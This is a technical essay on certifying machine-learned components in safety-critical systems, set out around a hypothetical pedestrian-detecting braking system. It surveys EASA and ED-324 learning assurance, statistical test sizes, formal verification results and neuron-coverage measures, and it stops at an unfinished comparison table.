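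The record of the training run lets engineers reproduce a model or find the cause of a fault. It also shows how the loss changed during training. If the loss keeps falling on the training images but rises on held-out images, the network is fitting peculiarities of the training set, and the engineers should have stopped earlier or used more data.

The chain still has a gap between the data set and the frozen model, because nobody can trace the 1,500 encounters to particular weights. Only tests can show whether the network learned to recognise wheelchair users. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the newest draft of EASA's concept paper, the agency describes the operational domain and the ODD as a "proxy" for traceability. They let an engineer establish that an image was within the conditions the evidence covers, but not why the detector gave its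 answer.

### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA arranges these steps in a W made of two Vs. The left V runs down from the component's requirements through the data to the training, and back up through checks on the trained model. The right V runs down from the model to the code and hardware, and back up through integration and system tests. The frozen model is at the middle peak, where the two Vs meet. The work to its left establishes whether the network has learned the right function, and the work to its right establishes whether the onboard computer calculates that function.

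The concept paper sets numbered objectives for the process, and Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise several of them. DM-07 and DM-08, on data management, cover setting quality requirements for the data and verifying the data against them. Under LM-02 and LM-05, applicants choose suitable performance measures and check the model against them on independent data that reflects operating conditions. LM-03 requires them to identify the training hardware and software. They must also qualify this environment if they want to rely on it as evidence that training reliably produces a safe model. EASA would prefer them to rely on it as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen model. For the braking team, a fault in the training program therefore matters only if the faulty model also passes its tests.

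LM-04 is one of the hardest objectives to meet. It requires a quantified limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data than on the data the developers used. Applicants usually combine extensive tests with theoretical measures of the model's complexity. EASA commissioned a research project, MLEAP, to look for practical methods. In its concept paper, EASA acknowledges that current technology may not be able to meet some of the paper's objectives.

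For this reason, the paper also covers applicants who cannot satisfy all the objectives. They have to reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as a runtime monitor. Engineers also need enough insight into the model to find errors and investigate accidents, and the system has to record data in operation. The braking team would want those recordings anyway, because if the car brakes late for a wheelchair user, the images become a test case for the next version.

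### A new level between system and software

The W has to be applied to a component, and existing aviation standards don't define a suitable one. They divide an aircraft into systems, and systems into items of software or hardware. EASA added a level between systems and items, which it calls the AI/ML constituent. EUROCAE and SAE International use the same idea in ED-324 / ARP6983, their draft joint standard for machine learning in aviation.

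SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the draft, defines the ML constituent as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. Engineers assure all of this as a single entity. In the braking system, the constituent would include the network, the code that scales and crops the camera image, and the code that turns the network's scores into boxes. The tracking component and the braking decision would be ordinary software outside the constituent.

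It makes sense to include the surrounding code within the boundary as well, because that code affects which pedestrians are detected. If a programmer raises the minimum score for a box from 0.5 to 0.6, the detector misses more pedestrians even though its weights haven't changed. A requirement on the weights alone would not cover this change.

The draft allows the constituent to contain several items, for example if the network runs on its own chip and the image scaling runs on another processor. The constituent can also be part of one item, for example if the network is a library inside a program that also does the tracking. The team then has to apply two kinds of assurance within that program.

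The braking team could have called its detector one large software unit, but it would then have had to give the assessor a unit design. A constituent has its own processes, in which engineers write its requirements and architecture, manage the data, design the model, validate the requirements and verify the results. They then hand the model to programmers, who follow the unchanged standards for software and hardware. Aviation has added a layer like this before, for computers that run programs from several aircraft systems at once.

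The draft also treats errors differently from ISO 26262. Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 as treating every failed unit test as serious, whereas the slides describe a performance-based approach in which engineers set thresholds and accept some error. But the slides go too far in calling safety in machine learning "synonymous" with performance at those thresholds, since SMIRK hit two pedestrians even though it met its requirement in every simulated scenario.

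### Carrying the model over into code

Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers and run it on a much smaller one in the vehicle. To prepare the trained network for the smaller computer, software tools may merge layers, change the number format or rearrange calculations. Test results for the frozen model apply to the car only if the onboard program behaves the same way, a property called semantics preservation. LM-06 requires applicants to document every such change and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour.

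Even the order of additions can matter. Computers often store numbers in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. In this format, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the 1 is too small to register. Hence:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The sums in a network are less extreme, but each layer adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and different processors add them in different orders. The resulting small differences can build up and move a pedestrian's score from 0.501 to 0.499, just below the threshold for drawing a box.

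The model description can prevent this by specifying the order of the operations and the number format as well as the weights. If the code follows the description exactly, the car's processor produces the same output as the reference model, bit for bit. Testers can compare the two outputs on any image without knowing whether it shows a pedestrian, so checking the code is much easier than testing the detector itself.

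Exact preservation restores conventional traceability below the model. Every function in the code implements a stated part of the description, so a reviewer can trace any line to its purpose. If a programmer has swapped the rows and columns of a table of weights, a comparison with the reference output will reveal the error. Structural coverage also becomes useful for finding code that belongs to no part of the description, though it cannot reveal what the network failed to learn.

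The description serves as the low-level requirements, as in the approach of Dmitriev and colleagues, so the code also reproduces any errors from training. The chain above the description is meant to catch these errors, and the argument for the code can be no stronger than the evidence for the frozen model.

Many teams cannot preserve the original model exactly because it is too large or too slow, so they quantise it, storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. With a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.0437 becomes 0.04. The simplest solution is to quantise before freezing. The team then tests the quantised model against the safety requirements, describes that model and implements it exactly. Quantisation can also make exact implementation easier, because integer additions give the same result in any order as long as no sum exceeds the available range.

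If a team quantises a network after testing it, the team has to argue that the quantised network differs harmlessly from the tested one. If no score changes by more than 0.01 on the test images and the detection threshold is 0.5, only boxes with original scores between 0.49 and 0.51 can appear or disappear, and testers can examine them individually. But other images might produce larger changes, and the team would need a mathematical bound on the rounding error to rule this out.

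Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers have to assess this fidelity after putting the pieces of software and hardware together, because checking each piece separately cannot confirm it. The program and the image scaling can each be correct on their own, yet the program may be written for red, green and blue values in a different order from the one it receives.

### What the team repeats after a change

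A chain of recorded steps also helps determine how much earlier evidence remains valid after a change. EASA's guidance requires an impact analysis whenever applicants change the onboard platform or the development environment, and earlier approval does not automatically carry over. The table shows the same reasoning for the braking system.

| Change | What the team repeats | What it can usually keep |
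|---|---|---|
| Retraining with 1,000 more encounters with wheelchair users | Checks on the new data, the training record, model tests for every group, the comparison of model and code, and vehicle tests | Hazard analysis, ODD and the code for the layers |
| New processor, same weights | The comparison of model and code, and timing tests | Evidence about the data and the model, if the outputs are identical |
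| Camera mounted 20 centimetres higher | The ODD's description of the view, data collection and every later step | Hazard analysis |
| Unlit roads added to the ODD | Every step from the ODD down, after a review of the hazard analysis | The code for the layers |

The first row shows the largest difference from ordinary software. When programmers repair the time-to-collision unit, they can follow the links and repeat the tests that depend on it. After retraining, the team has to repeat the model tests for every group, because new wheelchair images can change how the detector responds to children. It should also compare the two versions encounter by encounter. An assessor will want to know about 12 children whom the old version detected and the new one misses, even if the new one has a better total because it recognises 30 more wheelchair users.

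Repeated testing gradually wears out the test set. Suppose a team trains 20 versions that all miss 1 wheelchair user in 1,000, and tests each on the same 5,000 encounters. A version misses 5 people on average, but has a 4% chance of missing at most one. If the results were independent, the probability that at least one of the 20 versions did this well would be:

1 − 0.96^20 = 0.56

The team would probably pick that version and report a miss rate of 1 in 5,000 or lower, although the detector is no better than the others. In practice, the versions would tend to miss the same people, so the effect would be smaller. The team can avoid this by choosing between versions on separate data and saving the final test set for the chosen one. If it reuses that set at each release, it needs to add new encounters from time to time.

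Both aviation authorities currently avoid the extreme case of a network that keeps learning in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI and plans to approve only learned AI at first. The draft of ED-324 has the same restriction.

### Comparable guidance for cars and other industries

The document closest to the braking team's work is ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and describes a safety life cycle for AI elements, from safety requirements through data and verification to monitoring on the road. It covers wrong outputs that occur without any malfunction, such as a pedestrian missed in low sun, as well as design mistakes and hardware failures. The team also has to write an assurance argument that connects the evidence to the safety requirements. All this resembles the left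 side of EASA's W, but aviation separates the frozen model more sharply from the code that implements it.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, is more general and helps a team decide whether it needs such methods. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I with existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the technology needs and methods to achieve them. For Class III, they cannot identify such properties and methods. A separate scale describes how the system uses the technology, so a network that makes safety decisions gets a different rating from one that only helps engineers during development.

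A small decision tree that reviewers can read might belong to Class I. The pedestrian detector would be in Class II if the team could show that methods such as those in this chain are adequate, but their adequacy is in dispute. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements for an assessor to check.

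AMLAS, the University of York's guidance that the SMIRK team followed, has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce evidence and a written argument for why the evidence is sufficient, and the six arguments together form the safety case for the learned component. This structure makes assumptions easier to find. For example, the argument about verification depends on test data that the developers did not use for training, and an assessor can look for proof of this under data management. AMLAS takes the component's safety requirements as given, so if they are wrong, the car can be dangerous even though the argument is sound.

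Yi Qi and colleagues (2022) break down the hazards instead. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, they adapt HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" to each part of a process and asks what could go wrong. Their analysis has three levels: the system, the machine-learning life cycle and the inside of the model. They tried it on an autonomous underwater vehicle.

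If the team applied the guide word "no" to the braking system at the system level, they would identify a failure in which the detector outputs no box for a person in the car's path. They could link this failure to a data set with no wheelchair users at dusk at the life-cycle level, and to an output that changes when the image changes slightly inside the model. This hierarchy of causes reaches into the network, which the other documents do not offer in this form, and helps the team decide which data to collect and which tests to run. But an entry such as "this layer's output is too sensitive" does not specify what the layer should do, so the analysis does not create software units.

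### An altitude adviser and the limits authorities set

Collins Aerospace's altitude network is an early example of an authority agreeing to evidence of this kind. Collins and the FAA chose this DAL D function as a low-risk trial, since a pilot decides whether to follow each recommendation.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins first submitted a white paper describing the network's design, intended use and ODD. The paper also covered the training data, how Collins collected and prepared it, and the training procedure, tools and settings. Finally, it included test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for an advisory function. Collins and the FAA then agreed how such evidence could satisfy the existing regulations. The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, the document it uses to settle novel questions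 on individual projects. The agreement applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

The case shows that an authority will accept evidence about data and training when the risk is low, but it is weak support for accepting such evidence for a pedestrian detector. The altitude network imitates an existing algorithm, so Collins could calculate the right answer for as many inputs as it wanted, while the braking team has to pay people to label images. The problem with low-level requirements also does not arise at DAL D. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, list the types of evidence without giving error limits or amounts of data, so another applicant could copy the structure of the agreement but not its thresholds.

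EASA works in the opposite order, issuing general guidance first and approvals later, and it limits which projects it will consider. For supervised learning, in which people label the training data, it initially excludes constituents with items at level A or B, citing little operational experience and the lack, as yet, of an accepted way to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it accepts only level D. In aviation, a failure that could kill people normally leads to level A or B, so a function comparable to the pedestrian detector would not be eligible.

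ED-324 has the same upper limit for aircraft. Its first issue covers only levels C and D, so engineers cannot use it if their hazard assessment results in a higher level. The two documents differ for air traffic control, where ground software has its own scales and 1 is the most critical level. The draft of ED-324 goes up to level 2 on one scale and level 3 on the other, but EASA's concept paper initially excludes both levels. A supplier of air traffic software could therefore comply with ED-324 and still find that EASA would not accept the application.

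These limits may loosen. According to mefby, EASA's newest draft would let an application with a proven net safety benefit drop by one assurance level, but not for the most catastrophic failures.

### Which documents are final

Most of this guidance was still in draft in September 2026. In August 2025, the working group's slides gave June 2026 as the target for ED-324, and Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected it in mid-2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still lists it as under development. The working group's undated web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

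The December date is probably more recent, because the same web page lists a planned report on information security, while the slides from August 2025 describe the group responsible for that topic as newly approved and still writing its charter. The delay is unsurprising, since SAE's first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, a public consultation followed (EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025)), and SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026. Applicants will have to wait longer for help in applying the standard, as EUROCAE's page gives June 2027 for the supporting information and worked use cases.

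EASA's rules are also incomplete. On 10 November 2025, the agency published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the notice as the first step of a longer rulemaking task. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its replies as of September. A second proposal has to apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA planned it for 2026.

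The concept paper is further along, but it is guidance rather than law. EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026, accepted comments until 12 August, and was still calling it "proposed" in September. EASA (2026) says this issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI. It also adds Level 3 applications, in which no human is present or a human supervises remotely. A driverless car would correspond to Level 3. A car whose driver can override the brakes is closer to Level 2, which the 2024 issue already covers.

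Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries ED-324 may not be ready in time to support its rules. Until both are final, an aviation applicant has to agree with the authority on the means of compliance for each project, as Collins did.

The third editions of ISO 26262 and of IEC 61508's software part are also pending. The braking team therefore has to work with the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and use ISO/PAS 8800 to explain how it covers the clauses the network cannot meet.

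### Can a sound process show that a network is safe?

A team could follow every step in the chain, with good labels, a complete training record and an exact copy of the model in the car, and still produce a detector that misses too many people in wheelchairs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has raised a similar concern about ED-324, because the draft emphasizes the development process more than evaluation of the deployed network.

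The FAA wants applicants to write requirements for measurable characteristics of the trained model and show that the deployed system meets them. These characteristics include how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones, how large an error to expect on new inputs and how confident the engineers can be in that estimate. Applicants would also have to measure how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and show that the data covers all valid inputs. For the braking network, this evidence would be mostly measured miss rates with confidence limits, along with tests in rain and poor light.

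Defenders of the process can reply that conventional software is in the same position. Authorities accept flight-control software without a measured failure rate because it was developed rigorously, but rigorous development cannot prove that the software will behave safely in every situation.

The comparison is fair, but it omits a difference in what reviewers can read. The conventional process produces readable designs at every level, so checking the process largely means checking the product. Reviewers of the time-to-collision unit, for example, can read d/v and judge whether it is right. In learning assurance, they read data requirements and training records, but the product itself is unreadable. Authorities also have decades of experience with aircraft whose software followed the conventional process. EASA cites the lack of such experience with learned systems as a reason for its exclusions.

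Test results alone would not be enough, because their value depends on how the team produced them. Suppose a detector misses only 1 wheelchair user in 1,500 test encounters, but images from 1,000 of those encounters were also in the training data. The result is then weak evidence of how well the network detects people who were not in that data. An assessor could find this overlap in the data records but not from the score alone. The purpose of the process evidence is therefore to establish that the tests of the finished network are fair, which is narrower than its purpose for conventional software.

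## Verifying the network as a single unit

A fair test of the finished detector also has to be large enough to reveal rare misses. Testers can combine unit tests, code inspection and a check of how the unit works with neighbouring units when they verify the time-to-collision unit, but they can only examine the detector's behaviour as a whole. They can sample that behaviour, try to prove statements about it, or work out what the rest of the car needs from the detector.

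### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose the detector misses a proportion p of encounters. If the encounters are independent, it gets through n of them without a miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The team wants a detector at or above the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Limit on the miss rate | Encounters needed, with no misses |
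|---|---|
| 1e-2 | 299 |
| 1e-3 | 2,995 |
| 1e-4 | 29,956 |

For small p, n is close to 3/p. Engineers call this 95% confidence, but the probability that the detector meets the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

Confirming the limit of 1 in 1,000 for wheelchair users therefore takes about 3,000 test encounters. The 1,500 in the earlier calculation are only enough to rule out a detector with twice the allowed failure rate.

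A detector that just meets the limit will almost certainly fail this test. Even one that misses 1 encounter in 20,000, half the limit of 1e-4, has only a 22% chance of getting through 29,956 encounters without a miss. To pass with 95% probability, it would have to miss fewer than 2 in a million. The team can make the test less harsh by allowing some misses, but it then needs about 47,400 encounters to allow one miss and 63,000 to allow two. It has to decide how many misses to allow before testing starts, because testers who keep adding encounters until the result looks good will eventually pass some bad detectors.

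Collecting 30,000 encounters that need braking takes 30 million hours of ordinary driving. Testers could stage them on a track in 2,500 hours, at five minutes each, but the result would then depend on how well the staged encounters match real ones.

### Redundant channels need the same test

Adding a radar channel seems to make testing much easier. If the camera and radar channels fail independently, each can be allowed to miss 1 encounter in 100, and 299 encounters are enough to check that rate.

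Suppose testers run both channels through the same 299 encounters and neither channel misses anyone. This supports an upper limit of 1e-2 on each channel's miss rate, but if their misses always coincide, the pair could also miss 1 encounter in 100. If each channel missed at that rate and their misses had a correlation of 0.1, the pair would exceed its limit of 1e-4 elevenfold but would still have a 72% chance of showing no joint miss in 299 encounters.

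If the team does not know the correlation, it has to test the pair jointly against 1e-4. This takes 29,956 encounters, the same number as for a single detector. The radar channel may still be worth having, because the pair is more likely to pass than a single detector is.

### Failure rates of one in a billion hours

For the most critical aircraft functions, the usual limit is 1e-9 failures per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in t hours is e^(−λt), so 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ requires about 3/λ failure-free hours. At 1e-9, that is 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years for one machine.

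In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded from calculations of this kind that statistical testing can't establish such rates. They added that redundant versions don't solve the problem, because experiments can't confirm that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, with no other evidence, a system that has run for t hours without failing has roughly an even chance of surviving another t hours. An engineer who claims a rate of 1e-9 failures per hour after a few thousand hours of testing must therefore have been almost as confident before the test. For conventional software, some of that confidence comes from a readable design, which the network lacks.

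Large fleets make some of this testing practical. A million cars driven for two hours a day cover 30 million hours in 15 days, enough to test against the braking system's limit of 1e-7, and 3 billion hours in about four years. The detector could run in the background without controlling the brakes, but the carmaker could not change it during the test. Someone would also have to find every miss. If the detector overlooks a pedestrian and the driver brakes gently, the log may contain nothing that looks like a failure.

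### What the sample has to represent

Pai expects aviation authorities to require numerical safety targets for learned components. Since a frozen network is deterministic, he defines its failure probability through the inputs. He adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that produce a wrong answer:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) × Pr(x)

Here 1(x) is 1 if the network answers input x wrongly and 0 otherwise, and Pr(x) is how often x occurs in use. The roads determine Pr(x), so the failure probability can change even if the network does not.

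Suppose a detector misses 1 encounter in 100,000 by day and 1 in 1,000 at night. If 5% of encounters happen at night, it misses about 6 in 100,000 overall, which meets the limit of 10 in 100,000. If customers drive more at night than the team assumed, and 20% of encounters happen then, it misses about 21 in 100,000, about twice the limit.

The sample-size formula is valid only under certain conditions. The test encounters must be independent of one another, and they must occur in the same proportions as in use unless testers correct for the difference. The labels must reveal every miss, and the network must not change between testing and road use. A larger sample does not compensate for violating any of these conditions.

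### A proposal for statistical certificates

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators certify networks by sampling. An authority would first publish an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of input disturbances, ε, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer would then use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to check whether the network's failure probability stays below δ.

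RoMA takes one image and creates many slightly disturbed copies. For each copy, it records the network's highest score for a wrong answer. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforms them if they don't, and uses the fitted curve to estimate how often a disturbance would cause an error. gRoMA averages the estimates over many images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

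The proposal divides the work sensibly. The authority decides in public how much risk is acceptable, and an independent laboratory can repeat the measurement without access to the weights. Levy and Perl's example is an emergency braking system with a limit of 1e-9 per hour. They say the example produces a "concrete, auditable certificate", but they report no measurements.

The numbers also rule out the example as described. To keep the error of an average below t with confidence 1 − α, Hoeffding's inequality requires this many samples:

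n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

With t = 1e-9 and the 99% confidence that Levy and Perl suggest, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer that processed a million images a second would need about 73,000 years. Even with a limit of 1e-4, n is 230 million. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bound is conservative, but not that it makes their own limit impossible to verify in practice.

Another weakness is RoMA's reliance on the normal curve. A probability of 1e-9 lies six standard deviations from the mean, and a few thousand samples include none that far out. The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from much larger probabilities. In one comparison, it estimated 94.44% where the true value was 94.61%. That is a good result, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times as large as 1e-9.

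For the braking team, gRoMA's most important limitation is that it disturbs only images that the network already classifies correctly. The calculation excludes any wheelchair user whom the detector misses in the undisturbed image, so a detector could miss every wheelchair user and still get an excellent score. The method also compares a probability per disturbed image with a limit per hour. It can measure how well correct detections withstand specified disturbances, but not the rate of hazardous misses.

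### Proving a property

Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a network meets a requirement, instead of testing it on a sample of inputs. An engineer gives a program the network, a constraint on the inputs and a constraint that the outputs must satisfy. The program searches for an input that meets the first constraint but breaks the second. It finds such a counterexample, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

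A network with two neurons is small enough to verify by hand. Let x be the distance to an obstacle in tens of metres, and let the car brake when y is greater than 0:

h1 = max(0, x − 1)

h2 = max(0, 1 − x)

y = 1.5 − h1 − h2

The engineer wants to prove that the car brakes for every obstacle within 20 metres, which means proving that 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 implies y > 0.

A quick check is to bound h1 and h2 separately. In this range, each lies between 0 and 1, so y is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too low to rule out a negative y because it is calculated with h1 and h2 both equal to 1, which never happens for the same x.

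Splitting the range at x = 1, where the neurons switch on and off, solves the problem:

- **From 0 to 1:** h1 = 0 and h2 = 1 − x, so y = 0.5 + x, which is at least 0.5.
- **From 1 to 2:** h1 = x − 1 and h2 = 0, so y = 2.5 − x, which is also at least 0.5.

The property holds for all the infinitely many distances in the range. If the engineer extends the range to 30 metres, the formula for the second case still applies, and x = 3 gives y = −0.5. This is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network once.

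Each neuron of this kind is either on or off, so 300 neurons have up to 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Current programs avoid checking most of these combinations by computing bounds first and splitting into cases only where the bounds are inconclusive. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on both the size of the network and how many neurons can switch within the input range.

#### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

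Guy Katz and colleagues published the best-known early verification program, Reluplex, in 2017. They applied it to 45 early neural networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 neurons. They tested ten properties, one of which states that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that there is no conflict. Some runs took seconds, others took days, and a few did not finish.

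These networks are now a standard benchmark in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs decided all 186 combinations of network and property, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47, with a limit of about two minutes per combination. Christensen and colleagues write that Reluplex proved the ten properties, but this overstates the result because some of the properties do not hold for every network.

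The competition's main track had 24 benchmarks, up from the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The table gives the best result by any single program on six of the 24.

| Task | Largest network | Property | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 weights | Correct advice for a range of positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
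| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 262,000 weights | Estimate stays in a range or moves in the right direction | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 1.8 million weights | Same answer after small changes to the image | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor objects (MetaRoom) | 7.4 million weights | Same answer after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Distance to a car in generated images | 68 million weights | Estimated distance close to the specified one | 8 | 12 | 1 |
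| Everyday photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million weights | Same answer after small changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Levy and Perl write that formal verification is intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. The last row is a counterexample to this as a general rule, although it covers only 18 cases. The traffic-sign networks are far smaller, but no program proved anything about them.

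#### How little of the road a proof covers

Most properties of image networks concern inputs close to a single image. In the MetaRoom benchmark, for example, the camera typically moves a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

The braking team could prove that its detector keeps reporting a particular pedestrian when every pixel changes slightly. The proof would cover more images than anyone could test, but they would all show the same person in the same place, so they would count as one encounter in the sample-size formula.

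Larger input changes make proofs harder and can require a less accurate network. One benchmark uses networks trained to be easy to verify on small photographs in ten categories. When each pixel value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, the better-verified of two networks was right on 83.5% of the original photographs, and its answer was proved to hold under every allowed change for 66.0%. With changes of up to 8 steps, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%, which is too large a loss of accuracy for a pedestrian detector.

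The benchmark closest to the detector uses YOLO, a family of networks that draw boxes around objects. The property being verified requires at least one box to keep identifying the same object. To make verification practical, the benchmark uses a version of YOLO with a much smaller network in place of its main part, and images of 52 by 52 pixels.

The property in the fifth row of the table is closer to one that matters on the road. Here the network is joined to a generator, a second network that draws a scene with a car at a specified distance. The input constraint can then describe "a car about 20 metres ahead" with five numbers instead of setting a condition on pixels. This partly avoids the grounding problem, but the proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw. If the generator never draws a pedestrian half hidden by a van, the proof does not cover that case.

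#### Errors in the verification programs

A proof's reliability depends on the program that produced it. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed program 94 times. The organisers caught some of these errors by including problems with known answers or hidden counterexamples.

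The second-placed program, Vibecheck, had no such errors. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, so an assessor would have reason to ask who had reviewed the code. The organisers eventually want to require every program to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check, in which case an assessor would need to trust only the checker.

Rounding in the car's processor can also invalidate a proof, because many verification programs prove results only for exact arithmetic. To allow for this, the team can prove a stricter limit on a score, such as 0.501 instead of 0.5, and show separately that rounding never changes the score by as much as 0.001.

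### A contract at the detector's boundary

Even a complete proof about the detector would not show that the car stops in time. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, approach the problem from the other side. They analyse the system without its network and calculate what the network would have to do to keep the system safe. Applied to the braking system, their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

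1. If the detector's outputs satisfy an assumption A, the rest of the car meets the safety goal.
2. The camera and the detector together satisfy A.
3. The whole car therefore meets the safety goal.

Engineers first check the rest of the car, assuming perfect perception. If the car can still hit someone, the fault lies in the braking decision or in the physics. This check could have revealed SMIRK's collision with the running woman.

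Next, a program builds the assumption A. It represents the controller and the vehicle as states and transitions, and marks the states that violate the safety goal. It then works backwards to find the network outputs that can lead to a violation, and forbids them. The result is the weakest sufficient assumption, meaning that a network is safe in this system if and only if it satisfies A.

Suppose the braking component needs reports in three consecutive images, and the camera takes 30 images before it is too late for the car to stop. A then accepts exactly the sequences that contain three reports in a row. A detector could satisfy A despite missing the pedestrian in 27 of the 30 images, as long as the other three are consecutive, whereas one that misses her in every third image, only 10 in total, could cause a collision.

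The contract also lets testers use recordings. Until the car brakes, the detector's outputs do not affect what the camera sees, so testers can play back a recorded encounter and check whether the outputs satisfy A. They don't have to repeat the drive for every new version of the detector.

#### The taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues tried the method on an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the centre line, and a conventional controller steers. The safety goal is to stay on the taxiway. They report that the assumptions were small and understandable, even when the network had many possible outputs.

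They did not prove the second premise. They consider a proof infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the surroundings precisely. Instead, they suggest using A as a runtime monitor and as a source of requirements for training and testing. They also ran the network on data to estimate how often it would violate A, and therefore how often a monitor would interrupt the aircraft.

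Such a monitor may not have access to the aircraft's true position, since the network is used to estimate it. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also build an assumption that refers only to the network's estimates. This assumption is stricter because it must rule out any sequence of estimates that could be unsafe for some true position.

A monitor that sees only the pedestrian detector's reports would be far too strict, because thirty images without a report could mean either an empty road or a missed pedestrian. The monitor would have to treat both as dangerous, and since a car usually has nobody in front of it, the car could hardly drive. An aircraft on a taxiway, by contrast, always has a centre line to follow. The braking team can use the contract for testing, where people have labelled the pedestrians, but it needs another sensor to monitor the contract on the road.

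The contract also has to allow for failures, since even a good detector will occasionally break it. *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (Pinto, Corso and Schmerling, 2023) lists probabilistic contracts for imperfect components among the field's research needs. A simple version for the braking example is that if the detector breaks A in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters and the other parts always work correctly, the car has at most 1e-7 hazardous misses per hour. The team would prove that the other parts work correctly and test the detector's failure rate on 29,956 encounters.

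### Measuring coverage by neurons

Testers also need to know which kinds of behaviour they have not yet tried. Code coverage can't show this, because one photograph runs all the code. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that this happens because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Researchers have therefore proposed counting only neurons that respond strongly.

Pei and colleagues (2017) introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. In the two-neuron network, x = 0 activates h2 and x = 2 activates h1, so these two tests give 100% neuron coverage. The car brakes correctly in both, so the tests do not reveal the failure at 30 metres.

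Ma and colleagues (2018) proposed finer measures in *DeepGauge*. They record the range of each neuron's output during training, divide it into sections and count how many sections the tests reach. They also count outputs outside the range. If the training data for the two-neuron network stopped at 20 metres, h1 never exceeded 1 during training. At 30 metres h1 is 2, which is outside the range, so the second measure would help a tester find the failure.

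Studies of whether high coverage correlates with finding more faults have had discouraging results. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li et al., 2019) argues that earlier successes probably came from the search for adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to fool a network. Such images are common throughout the regions that coverage measures define, so a search can find them whether or not it increases coverage.

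Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested the idea more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified test-image generators to also aim for higher neuron coverage. The resulting tests found fewer faults, looked less natural and were biased towards some of the network's answers. This is evidence against using neuron coverage as a target, but neurons that no test activates may still help indicate which images to collect next.

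### What each method can replace

Standards expect several kinds of evidence about a software unit, and the four methods replace different parts of it.

| Method | What it can replace | What it cannot replace |
|---|---|---|
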